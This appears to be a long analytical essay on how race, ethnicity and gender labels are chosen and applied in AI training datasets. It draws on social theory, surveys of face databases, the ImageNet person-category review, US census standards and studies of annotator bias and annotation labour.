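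On this account, the label on the portrait is almost purely external categorisation, because the man never hears of it. If he would call himself "Baloch", the label is false as a statement of how he identifies. It may still be true as a record of how outsiders classify him, provided that the annotators resemble the outsiders he meets. Three annotators in Nairobi, for example, may agree on a label for him while landlords in Birmingham classify him differently.

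According to *Socially-assigned race and health*, most studies of the race that others assign to a person ask "How do other people usually classify you in this country?", and the rest rely on an interviewer's observation. The sportsman might answer "Asian" in Britain and "Baloch" in Pakistan, and both answers would be right. A requester who wants labels of perceived race could check annotators' labels against such answers, but a label is incomplete unless it specifies a place.

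Rogers Brubaker warns against assuming that there is a group behind every category. A census can count millions of people under a heading even if they have little in common and never act together, so in *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004) he urges researchers to study how people use categories. On this view, if a dataset contains five thousand portraits labelled "South Asian", workers chose the same answer five thousand times. Each choice may be sound, but it is a mistake to treat the portraits as a sample of a people and report what South Asians look like. Hirschauer's *Telling People Apart* (2023) similarly proposes "human differentiation" as a general term for the many ways of sorting people, so that sociologists describe the sorting and stop treating kinds of people as ready-made.

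Categories can still do harm. Brubaker (2020), in *Difference and Inequality*, traces much inequality to positions such as jobs, and to who gets them, but argues that some of it attaches directly to categories of persons, above all in the distribution of honour. Brubaker also thinks inequality has grown in recent decades but become less strictly tied to categories. If so, a label predicts a person's circumstances less well than it once did, which gives some support to Monk's case for finer measures.

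### Loops, positions and statuses

Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying rocks because people can learn how others classify them and may change in response, which then alters the category. He called this the looping effect. His best-known case is multiple personality, which a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. More unhappy people then showed the symptoms, and the symptoms grew stranger. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and doctors had to revise what they thought they knew about the condition.

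The meaning of a category of people changes over time, though institutions, experts and the people in the category can keep it stable for a while. "South Asian" on the portrait would be right or wrong relative to what the category means at the time. An accurate label can go out of date just because the people it describes have begun to call themselves something else. People can also leave a category as they become better off. Among respondents who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, Saperstein and Penner found that those who had been through long-term unemployment had about 36% higher odds of still identifying as Hispanic in 2002. Because the people who left were doing better, those who still identified as Hispanic were worse off on average than the original group. A loop needs a person who knows about the classification, and the sportsman doesn't know about his. Evidence about how AI systems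 are used is needed to tell whether they produce loops anyway.

Sally Haslanger's answer has more to do with how people are treated than with ideas. In a 2000 paper, reprinted in *Resisting Reality* (2012), Haslanger defines race and gender as positions in a hierarchy. Roughly, a group is racialised if its members are subordinate or privileged in some respect, such as economically or legally, and are marked out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of ancestry in a certain part of the world. The definition of gender has the same form, with presumed reproductive role in place of presumed ancestry. Haslanger offers these as the concepts that people fighting injustice ought to use, whatever they ordinarily mean by "race" and "gender".

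To call the sportsman "South Asian" is then to claim that, where he lives, people take his body as a sign of South Asian ancestry and he is better or worse off as a result. Annotators can get this wrong even when they all agree, because they can see his face but not how employers, neighbours or the police treat him. A cropped photograph may not even show which country he is in. Evidence about his life would settle the matter.

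The standard objection to Haslanger's definition is that it wrongly excludes some people. Under it, a woman who had escaped all subordination would not count as a woman. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins argued in 2016 that the definition also excludes some trans women, because others do not see them as female, and that a just account must include gender as an identity as well as a social position. Applied to race, the objection suggests that an identity label could correctly describe how others treat a man without describing how he sees himself.

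The Icelandic philosopher Ásta, in *Categories We Live By* (2018), holds that other people confer social categories, much as a baseball umpire calls strikes. The umpire tries to judge whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but the call is what makes the pitch a strike, even if the umpire misjudged the ball's path. Every conferred status works this way. Someone with the right standing tries to judge whether a person has some other feature, and that judgement changes what the person may and may not do in that context. Some statuses come from an official with formal authority, such as a registrar who records a baby's legal sex. Others come from whoever has enough standing in the room, so the same man may be an insider at one party and an outsider at the next.

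When annotators label the sportsman, they are presumably trying to track his ancestry. They may be mistaken about it, as the umpire may be about the ball. Whether they are also mistaken about his *status* depends on whether they had the standing to confer one.

### Could the annotators be wrong?

Suppose all three annotators answer "White", but nobody who meets the man treats him as White. Under Haslanger's theory, the label is false, because the man had his social position before the annotators saw the photograph and they misdescribed it. Under Ásta's theory, whether the label is false depends on what authority it has, and where.

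A Mechanical Turk worker who labels a South Asian man White has no authority to make him White in Lahore or Birmingham. If the label is in a test set that an auditor uses to measure how a system treats South Asian men, it is an error on either theory, and the audit will leave him out. But a shopping website might run a classifier on profile photographs and choose which offers to show by predicted race. If the classifier predicts that he is White, he gets the offers for White customers, even if everybody outside the site would disagree. The prediction settles his status on the site as an umpire's call settles a play. The annotators who supplied the training labels contributed to that status, though none of them could have conferred it alone, and the company that acts on the output has most of the authority.

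Both theories make a person's status depend on how others treat them, but Ásta allows a status to exist within a single website, whereas Haslanger's concept requires a pattern of advantage or disadvantage. One website treating the man as White would barely change his position in society. If landlords, banks and employers all relied on the same prediction, their treatment of him would become a large part of his position, and a label that began as a mistake could become partly true.

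The first premise is true on all these accounts, but its consequences differ. If a category is a habit of perception, as Tajfel and Turner argue, annotators can only report their own perceptions, and disagreement between them is information about the annotators. If it is a social position, annotators can report a fact about the society in the photograph, so a requester should choose people who know that society and check their labels against evidence of how people are treated there. If it is a conferred status, the requester has to ask who will act on the label, because that determines whether the annotators are describing the man or helping to confer a status on him.

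## Where the label list comes from

The three annotators chose the sportsman's race from a list of four, and neither they nor he had any say in what was on it. The premise that others impose the categories depends partly on whether this is typical.

Smart and colleagues think requesters usually rely on state categories, which are categories of people that a government defines for its censuses, documents and laws. People see these categories on identity cards and on forms at hospitals, schools, prisons and workplaces.

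Companies have a practical reason to borrow categories from the law, which has usually supplied a list by the time they start collecting demographic data. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, most corporate lawyers advise against collecting data on race or sexuality unless the law requires it, and organisations generally start only once a law or company standard defines discrimination narrowly enough to enforce.

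### Categories made for administration

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott argues that governments simplify the people they govern because officials cannot tax, conscript or vaccinate a population they cannot describe. Villages often managed well with local names and measures, but outsiders could not follow them, so states replaced them with standard ones. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines complained that many Filipinos had no fixed surname, which made it hard to keep track of taxpayers. Officials compiled a catalogue of surnames and sent a few pages to each town, so in some towns every family ended up with a name starting with the same letter.

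Identity labels, such as a race label on a portrait, closely fit Scott's description of the facts that officials collect. Officials record only what they have a use for, as it stood on one date, and they put everyone into the same standard form so that they can add people up.

But Scott doesn't think simplification is harmful in itself, since governments need it for public health and poor relief as well as for surveillance. On his account, the great disasters of state planning also required an excessive faith in scientific design, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. Smart and colleagues borrow Scott's warning without these conditions, which makes it sound more general than it is. A technology firm that sorts faces has much less power over people than an authoritarian state, but the two can be combined. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade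 and colleagues, 2020) cites the Chinese government's use of face classifiers trained to pick out people who look like Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine what happens to people who fit a classification scheme badly. Most schemes have a residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for whatever the designers did not foresee. This category makes the scheme look complete but hides its failures, because the people in it may have nothing in common except that no other category suited them.

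Face datasets have residual categories too. In MORPH, a collection of photographs from public records, 33 people appeared under more than one race. According to the procedure quoted by Scheuerman and colleagues, MORPH's creators gave some of these people the race that appeared on at least half of their photographs. For others, the creators looked at the photographs and chose a race if most of the team agreed. They recorded anyone they still found hard to place as "Other". UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 faces, offers White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", and a Balochi sportsman could plausibly be labelled White, Asian, Indian or "Others".

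Being recorded as "Other" does little harm if nobody acts on it. Bowker and Star's main example is apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, in which the government did act on its categories. Officials assigned everyone to a race, which determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children could attend. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* lists the categories as Black, White, Coloured and Indian. Officials judged people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", applied these criteria inconsistently, and reclassified many people, some several times. In 1966 a white school expelled Sandra Laing because of how she looked, although both her parents were officially White, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. They made her White again the next year. Bowker and Star use the term "torque" for the way a scheme can twist a life like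 this.

Apartheid is a useful guide to who bears the consequences when a person does not fit a classification scheme. Laing had to change schools, while the scheme continued with small amendments. Apartheid is a poor guide to how much harm a label list does, because police do not enforce most lists, and a man whom a dataset records as "Others" will probably never find out.

### What 92 face databases recorded

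If requesters copied their governments' categories, label lists from the same country should look alike. Scheuerman and colleagues collected the evidence to check this. In December 2019 they searched two large libraries of computing research for papers on face recognition, and kept 277 published between 2014 and 2019. They listed every image database the papers mentioned and kept the 92 that included people. They then read each database's documentation to find out whether it recorded race or gender, where the categories came from, and how they were applied.

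Of the 92 databases, 34 had no information on race or gender. Another 25 gave only summary figures, such as the percentage of women. VGGFace2 was the only one of these 25 with a stated source for its categories. Its creators took ethnicity from Freebase, a public database of facts. The remaining 33 had gender labels for every image, and 15 of them also had labels for race, which here includes ethnicity and skin colour.

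| Among databases that labelled every image | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 33 |
| Gave a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |
| Explained how the images were labelled | 6 | 4 |

Someone who downloaded one of these databases could usually not find out why it had the categories it had. Scheuerman and colleagues contrast this with the extensive documentation of lighting, image quality and camera angles. Their survey covers practice up to 2019 in databases that academics used, not the private collections of companies. Some researchers were already more open about their categories. FairFace, for example, names the US census as its starting point.

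The lists of races varied. The Radboud Faces Database, a Dutch set, had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a set of public figures' faces, had White, Asian, Black and Indian. The 10k US Adult Faces Database had seven, which its creators took from questions commonly put to Mechanical Turk workers. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, one of the largest collections, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", words from the race science of earlier centuries. Some databases used US census categories, but none of their creators discussed how the census had arrived at them.

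For gender, almost every database used "male" and "female" or an equivalent pair, although Colorado and some other US states already allowed a non-binary entry on a driving licence. PubFig was an exception, with labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was built to test commercial face classifiers for bias, and its creators said they used two genders because those classifiers did. An audit that takes its labels from the product being tested cannot show how the product treats people whom those labels leave out.

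This evidence supports the claim that requesters choose the categories, but counts against the idea that they mostly copy the state's. Many seem to have listed whichever groups came to mind in their own country or field. That may be worse than copying, because a census publishes its definitions, while nobody can look up what "Indian" was supposed to mean in PubFig.

### ImageNet's 2,832 kinds of person

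The best-known label list belongs to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that helped start the boom in modern AI. Its creators, at Princeton and Stanford, wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible. In 2009 they took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton psychologists and linguists had begun in 1985. They searched the internet for images of each noun and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check the results. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Workers could reject a picture but could not suggest a better word for the person in it.

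ImageNet had 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of person. In September 2019, Crawford and Paglen drew attention to the racist and misogynistic slurs among these, and to judgements of character that no photograph could support. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure" and a "loser", and a young woman lying on a beach towel was labelled a kleptomaniac. Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although the difference in rank is not visible. The categories also included nationalities, among them "Pakistani", which might fit the sportsman.

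Crawford and Paglen's main objection is that a training set of this kind assumes that every concept has a fixed, visible essence. Deleting the offensive words from the label list would leave that assumption in place.

ImageNet's creators had begun their own review a year earlier and had stopped most downloads in January 2019. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that twelve graduate students read the 2,832 categories and marked 1,593 as unsafe. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these were offensive in any context and the other 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning that they could offend in some contexts. The sensitive categories included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist".

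Crowd workers then rated the other 1,239 categories by how easily each word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team judged 1,081 of them, such as "vegetarian" and "policyholder", too hard to show in a picture because they scored below 4. That left 158, fewer than 6% of the original list.

The ratings measured whether people could imagine a category, which differs from whether a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing visible marks a girl or woman as a daughter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that calling a category safe does not mean it is possible or ethical to infer it from a picture. They also ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which would describe what the picture shows without assigning the person to a category.

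Yang and colleagues use the category "Bahamian" to explain how categories that cannot be recognised by sight passed the original checks. People from the Bahamas mostly look like people from many other places. But an image search for "Bahamian" returned people in traditional costume, and workers could agree on those pictures, so the category filled with pictures of costumes that Yang and colleagues say Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A "Pakistani" category built this way might well be more likely to include people in traditional dress than a man in sports kit.

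The team trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it reached 89% accuracy on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. The pictures in that category were largely of ancient artefacts, which have distinctive colours and shapes. High accuracy therefore does not show that a category is a sensible way to sort photographs of people.

The review made the list much better but did not change who controlled it. A dozen students at one university decided which words were offensive, although the team planned to let the public report others. Most ImageNet users were slow to adopt the new list. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) looked at 65 image models in a popular public library and found that only one had been trained on the cleaned version, which came out in 2021, although 20 of the models were newer than that. They also found that the 158 surviving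 categories still included "stranger" and "friend", which describe a relationship to someone outside the picture, and that every picture under "rapper" showed a Black man.

They conclude that labelling human identity from images is inherently problematic. That seems too strong if it covers every label for people. Yang and colleagues mention identifying swimmers so that a safety system can watch over them, and a picture can show a swimmer about as clearly as a traffic light. The conclusion is much more convincing for "daughter", "Bahamian" and races, where a picture gives at most a clue.

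The team did use state categories when it checked whether the remaining pictures showed a fair mix of people. It started with a list of 11 characteristics from US anti-discrimination law, including race, religion, disability and age, and decided that only colour, gender and age could be seen in a photograph. It also took its age groups from the law, so its annotators had to sort adults into 18 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65. The boundary at 40 reflects US federal law, which protects workers from age discrimination from that birthday, rather than how faces age.

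### How a government changes its list

State categories also change. The US government's list of races and ethnic groups comes from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued in 1977. OMB has revised it twice, in 1997 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The table shows where each version's definitions would put two Baloch men in the United States, possibly cousins, one with family from Pakistan and the other with family from Iran.

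| Version | Minimum categories | Family from Pakistan | Family from Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races, with Hispanic origin recorded separately | Asian or Pacific Islander | White |
| 1997 | Five races, with Hispanic or Latino recorded separately | Asian | White |
| 2024 | Seven categories in one question | Asian | Middle Eastern or North African |

All three versions put the cousins in different categories, and the second man is no longer classified as White in 2024, though nothing about him has changed. Until then he would have counted as White in federal statistics even if employers and police treated him as a foreigner. The Data Foundation lists this among the common criticisms of the 1997 standard.

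The rules for deciding who belongs where changed as well. Under the 1977 version, officials were to assign a person of mixed background to the category that best reflected how the person's community recognised them. This is uncomfortably close to South Africa's test of "general acceptance or repute", although the American categories served purposes such as civil rights reporting. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method and let people choose more than one race. OMB (2024) combined race and ethnicity in a single question, again allowing multiple answers, and required agencies to collect more detail than the seven categories unless they obtained an exemption. An experiment alongside the 2010 census had found that people were more likely to answer a combined question than two separate ones.

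In 2026 the status of the new standard is uncertain. It took effect in March 2024, but agencies have until 2029 to comply. In March, OMB (2026) gave them an extra year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that in September the Trump administration proposed removing the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) says the proposal is likely to face legal challenges. It was still a proposal in December, when Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warned that removing the questions would damage Native American rights and funding.

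A requester who promises to use "the census categories" has to say which ones, because five-race and seven-category forms will exist side by side for several years and the next census may not ask about race at all. Label lists can also include a category before official lists do. FairFace had a separate Middle Eastern category in 2019, five years before the federal government did.

The government also attaches warnings to its list. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, issued by OMB, describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and says they do not attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Agencies must not use them to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. A requester who copies the names into a drop-down menu can easily leave these warnings out. An annotator who labels someone in a photograph "Asian" is using the category in a way OMB did not intend,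 since its standard relies mainly on people describing themselves.

### The case for using official categories

Requesters still have a good reason to start from an official list. Discrimination law and official statistics use these categories, so an auditor who wants to show that a system breaks the law or misrepresents a population needs labels that match them. For example, if 3% of the chief executives in an image generator's pictures look Asian, the auditor needs to know what share of real chief executives are Asian to judge whether that is too few. The best available figure will come from a government survey that uses the government's definition of "Asian".

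Andrus and Villeneuve, who are otherwise critical of such categories, agree that they are easy to measure and act on, and that they show differences between groups fairly clearly. In their example, many US state and local authorities left race out of their early Covid-19 figures. Until the data improved, this largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were.

Smart and colleagues answer with Monk's argument that state categories are too coarse to show inequality within a category, such as between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned Black men. The Iranian cousin illustrates the same problem. An auditor following the 1997 standard would have counted him as White, so any discrimination against men like him would have appeared only as slightly worse figures for White people.

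This is a strong objection to using only the official list, but not much reason to abandon that list. Auditors can often record finer categories and combine them into the official ones when they need a comparison, which is roughly what the 2024 standard asks of federal agencies. An auditor who had recorded the cousin as "Iranian" could have counted the cousin as White for one purpose and separately for another, which would be impossible if the auditor had recorded only "White". Skin tone, though, needs its own measurement because it varies within the official categories and overlaps between them.

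Another advantage of official lists, which Smart and colleagues do not discuss, is that the public has some say in them. Before the 2024 revision, a working group of federal agencies held regular listening sessions and OMB invited public comments, although OMB made the final decision. Nobody consulted the public about WordNet's nouns, or about whether PubFig should have a label for women. The objection that other people choose the categories therefore usually applies more strongly to a list that a requester invents in private than to one borrowed from a census.

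People outside the United States mostly lack that advantage. Americans of Iranian descent could ask their government for a separate category, and in 2024 they got one. A sportsman in Karachi had no comparable way to influence the list, and neither did an annotator in Nairobi who has to decide whether to label him Asian or White, even though requesters may apply the list to both of them.

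## Who decides which label is correct

An annotator in Nairobi who must label a sportsman Asian or White cannot change the options but can choose between them. If the annotator chooses freely, the label records how one person in Kenya saw a face. If the requester also influences the choice through instructions, corrections and pay, the label is closer to a record of the answer the requester wanted.

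Smart and colleagues think requesters mostly decide which label is correct. They also think annotators' backgrounds influence the labels, and it isn't obvious how both can be true of the same label.

### Labelling faces in Sofia

The claim about requesters is based mainly on fieldwork that Miceli and colleagues did in mid-2019. They visited a company in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, who earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. They also visited a smaller company in Sofia, Bulgaria, which sent work to about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or by the label. The researchers watched the work, sometimes joined in, and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin company that orders labelled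 images.

One job in Sofia closely resembled the sportsman's case. A local computer-vision company was building a face recognition model for mobile phones, and sent the kind of pictures people keep on their phones, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. A short email told annotators to draw a box around each face and record a sex (male or female), an age group, and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The email did not explain how to tell a Latino face from a Caucasian one, and the list had no category for people from the Middle East, where almost all the annotators came from.

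The annotators found the job easy. Ali, who managed it and also labelled faces, told the researchers that nobody had asked any questions about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear.

Miceli and colleagues interpret this ease through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as natural. On this reading, the annotators had no questions because the client's categories seemed self-evident to them and they took it for granted that the client knew best.

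But people also have no questions when they simply agree, so in an interview, agreement looks the same as an imposition nobody noticed. Most of the Sofia annotators also spoke low or intermediate English, the language of the interviews, and Miceli and colleagues admit that some gave oversimplified answers as a result. The list itself is better evidence, because it is hard to believe that refugees from the Middle East, asked to write down the world's main ethnicities, would have left out their own.

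Apart from the list of options, though, the client imposed very little on this job. It had no rule for who was Latino, and nobody asked for one, so each annotator guessed. The premise that others impose the categories is therefore true of the options here, but that does not mean the client determined the label on any particular face.

### Guessing what the client wants

On other jobs, annotators had doubts and passed them up to their superiors. In Buenos Aires, an annotator who was unsure asked a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who asked the quality department, who asked the contact person at the client. Annotators rarely settled a question among themselves. Eva, the founder of the company in Sofia, said of clients' interpretations, "we usually obey everything that they say".

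Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. People across the annotation companies defined quality in roughly the same way, as doing what the client expects, so an annotator who disagrees with the client counts as wrong even when the client is mistaken.

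Asking the client makes sense for many jobs. In another Sofia project, annotators marked damage on photographs of cars, probably for an insurance app. Only the client's answer matters in deciding whether a scratch counts as severe for that app. A phone software company doesn't have the same authority to decide whether a man is Latino, but the Sofia company asked the client in both cases.

The client can influence annotators even without giving instructions. A large corporation that was trying out several annotation companies before hiring one asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. It let the team invent the categories. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several members worried that they didn't know what the client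 expected. Nati, a quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

This was a sales pitch, so the team had more reason than usual to please. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and they expected power tensions to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. Their fieldwork is therefore a good account of how clients come to decide what a label means, but it took place where one would most expect clients to do so.

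Freelancers on crowdsourcing platforms have no manager to ask about a label, but they have a strong financial reason to guess which one the client wants. Denton and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid. Requesters keep the labels even when they reject them. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices*, about a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, reports that someone can spend seven hours on a task and lose part of the pay because the client is unhappy with the work. Software now does much of the supervising. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by Germany's international development agency, draws on more than 35 expert interviews to describe digital workplaces that measure and observe data workers.

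Pay can change a label. Suppose a platform pays only for answers that match the majority of three annotators. One of them thinks the Balochi sportsman is White, but correctly expects 60% of other annotators to say South Asian. An answer matches the majority if at least one of the other two annotators also gives it, so answering "South Asian" earns the money 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), while the honest answer earns it only 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If all three annotators reason like this, they will all say South Asian, and the labels will not show that 40% of annotators would otherwise have called him White.

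Requesters can also check annotators against "gold" answers set in advance. Smart and colleagues point out that these often come from the requesters or their in-house staff. In that case, an annotator does better to guess what the requester thinks than what other annotators think.

### What requesters leave unsaid

The email to Sofia did not define "Latino", perhaps because its writer thought no definition was needed. Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) held workshops for *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, asking people who build AI systems how they obtain, clean and label data. These practitioners often assumed that everyone would understand a task in the same way, and so overestimated how simple it was. Their assumptions fitted the data badly, because data are messy and ambiguous.

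*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) reports that requesters also hold naive ideas about who workers are and what they can do, and choose them with improvised tests that do not respect their expertise. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) connects this to the history of piecework, in which manufacturers paid by the item and treated "unskilled" workers as interchangeable parts. If annotators were interchangeable, it would not matter who fills the gaps in the instructions.

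Who does the labelling seems to matter. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed people who collect images and label them with identity concepts, such as demographic categories and items of clothing. Some were freelancers and others worked for outsourcing companies. The researchers looked at the workers' positionality, meaning how a person's place in society shapes what that person sees and takes for granted.

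The team found that positionality influenced workers' decisions when they collected and labelled images. When clients' instructions did not explicitly address positionality, the work could produce unintended social biases. Workers and clients often understood the same concept quite differently. The team criticises the usual practice of treating the effects of position as errors to remove, and recommends accepting that people classify from a particular position. Interviews and observation are a good way to find out how a worker's background affects a dataset, but they cannot show what share of the labels it changed.

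This is consistent with the 2019 fieldwork, in which clients had the last word, because clients can only settle the doubts that workers raise with them. Workers decide the other cases themselves, which on the face-labelling job in Sofia meant every face. An annotator who has no doubt about who looks Latino will not ask the client, so the client will never find out that the two of them mean different things by "Latino".

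### Does an annotator's ethnicity change the label?

Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, measured how much labels depend on the labeller. They recruited 98 people in 21 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Half were women, and the participants were split equally among the seven ethnicities on FairFace's list. The portraits also came from FairFace. To make the faces comparable, the researchers kept only portraits of people aged 27 to 40 with a neutral expression and a plain background, which left 56 portraits, four for each combination of sex and ethnicity.

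Each participant saw 14 portraits, one from each combination. They estimated each person's income on a slider from "low" to "high" and answered questions about how warm, competent, high in status and competitive the person seemed. Psychologists use these four traits to measure stereotypes.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor accounts for divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of 0 means no effect. "Combination" means that labellers of different ethnicities responded differently to the ethnicity of the portrait.

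| What participants judged | Labeller's ethnicity | Portrait's ethnicity | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Competition | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Competence | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Warmth | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.08 (not significant) |

In a sample this small, chance alone produces some apparent effect. With seven groups and 98 people, a factor that had no effect would still average about 0.06 in the first and third columns, and about 0.01 in the second. So the labeller's ethnicity had no detectable effect on the average income estimate. The combination did have a real effect, but it is smaller than 0.14 suggests.

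The ethnicity of the person in the portrait mattered most for almost every judgement. Taken together, labellers from all seven groups thought that faces of some ethnicities belonged to richer people than faces of others. These estimates correlated strongly with how high in status the person seemed (0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Male and female labellers did not differ significantly.

Haliburton and colleagues conclude that recruiting a varied group of labellers may not be enough. A mixed group's labels would still reflect the biases its members share, and this evidence suggests that they share many of them.

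The experiment is a limited guide to identity labels because participants judged income and character, not ethnicity. There were only eight portraits for each ethnicity, so a couple of unusually smart haircuts could have raised a whole group's estimated income. The researchers did not know the real incomes of the people in the portraits, so they could tell that labellers differed but not who was closer to the truth. They also chose not to examine which groups favoured which. The best evidence on race itself is the small study, mentioned earlier, in which White adults rated faces as somewhat more Asian than Asian adults did.

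### Judging the writer of a text

People who label text often can't see the writer and have to infer their identity from the words. In 2014, Dong Nguyen and colleagues turned this into an online game in which thousands of players guessed the gender and age of Twitter users from their tweets. More than 10% of the users did not write in a way the players associated with their sex, and players often thought older users were younger than they were.

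Adding players would not have fixed this. If most people think that a certain woman writes like a man, a larger crowd will only be more certain that she is one. The game had an outside check, since the researchers could compare the guesses with what they knew about the users. A requester who pays three strangers to label an author's gender usually has no such check. (Inferring gender from names, which is common in audits, brings problems of its own.)

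In other tasks annotators don't record the author's identity, but it affects their answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) examined several widely used collections of tweets that annotators had rated for toxicity. Annotators tended to rate tweets with typical features of Black American English as more toxic. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they had these features or if their writers identified themselves as African American.

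The researchers then told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in or the likely race of its author. Annotators who were told the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet in Black American English offensive. Smart and colleagues write that the bias "completely disappeared", which is stronger than the finding. The bias would disappear only if these tweets were rated offensive at the same rate as similar tweets in other kinds of English.

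The change may have happened either because annotators understood the tweets better or because they did not want to seem racist. Psychologists call the second a demand effect, and it is much like Nati's attempt to work out what the client would value.

The two explanations predict different ratings. If annotators understood the dialect better, their ratings should have become milder for friendly tweets that outsiders misread, but stayed much the same for real insults in that dialect. If they were worried about seeming racist, their ratings should have become milder for insults too. An overall fall in offensive ratings fits both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

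If telling annotators the dialect helps them understand the text, it improves the labels. If it produces a demand effect, it replaces one error with another, and the people most likely to suffer are Black users who receive abuse in their own dialect, which a model trained on the milder labels would tend to miss. Under either explanation, the remedy also has a drawback, because to stop annotators from misjudging a group of authors, the requester first has to sort authors into groups, using their language as evidence.

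Later research has also found that ratings vary with the rater's identity. Haliburton and colleagues cite work from 2022 by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, in which raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ rated the toxicity of online comments differently from raters who identified as neither.

By 2026 the same question had arisen in training general-purpose AI systems, which developers adjust to fit human values by collecting annotators' judgements of text on a large scale. Arzberger et al. (2026) argue that developers still treat these annotators as interchangeable instruments for producing objective labels. Whether a person finds a text fair depends partly on their experiences and cultural norms, so the values a model learns depend on whom the developer hired. As with toxicity, these judgements involve identity indirectly, since an annotator needs some idea of what Pakistanis are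 like to decide whether a joke about them is fair.

### Workers in poorer countries judging people in richer ones

Annotators may also live far from the people they judge. Many live in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and label material from richer countries, whose companies also use the finished models. A worker in Nairobi who has never been to the United States may be deciding which Americans look Latino. Smart and colleagues call this pattern "inverse WEIRD", in contrast to psychology's reliance on people in rich Western countries.

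Smart and colleagues call this a likely possibility but present no measurements of it. They infer it from research on cultural differences in how people categorise one another and from where much of the workforce is located. They also say it is intuitive to expect more mistakes when annotators judge material far removed from their own experience. That is reasonable, but a requester would need measurements to know how many mistakes there are and which way they skew.

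The 2019 fieldwork provides some support for this. In Sofia, refugees from the Middle East sorted faces for a Bulgarian client into categories that included "Afroamerican". An intern assessing the company's social impact said it was hard to explain the nuances of race and gender to workers with a different mother tongue. The Buenos Aires company does not fit the pattern, however, because most of its clients were large firms from Argentina or the surrounding region.

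The academic datasets don't fit it very well either. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled both FairFace and ImageNet. Haliburton and colleagues cite studies from 2010 to 2018 which found that most of the platform's workers lived in the United States or India and that, in one sample, over 70% identified as white. Commercial annotation may look quite different, but many of the best-known labels probably came from a pool that included many Americans.

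Living far away also doesn't necessarily mean knowing less. Someone who grew up in the Middle East might identify the Balochi sportsman's background better than most Americans would. An annotator needs to know enough to label the particular face, and their country is only a rough guide to whether they do.

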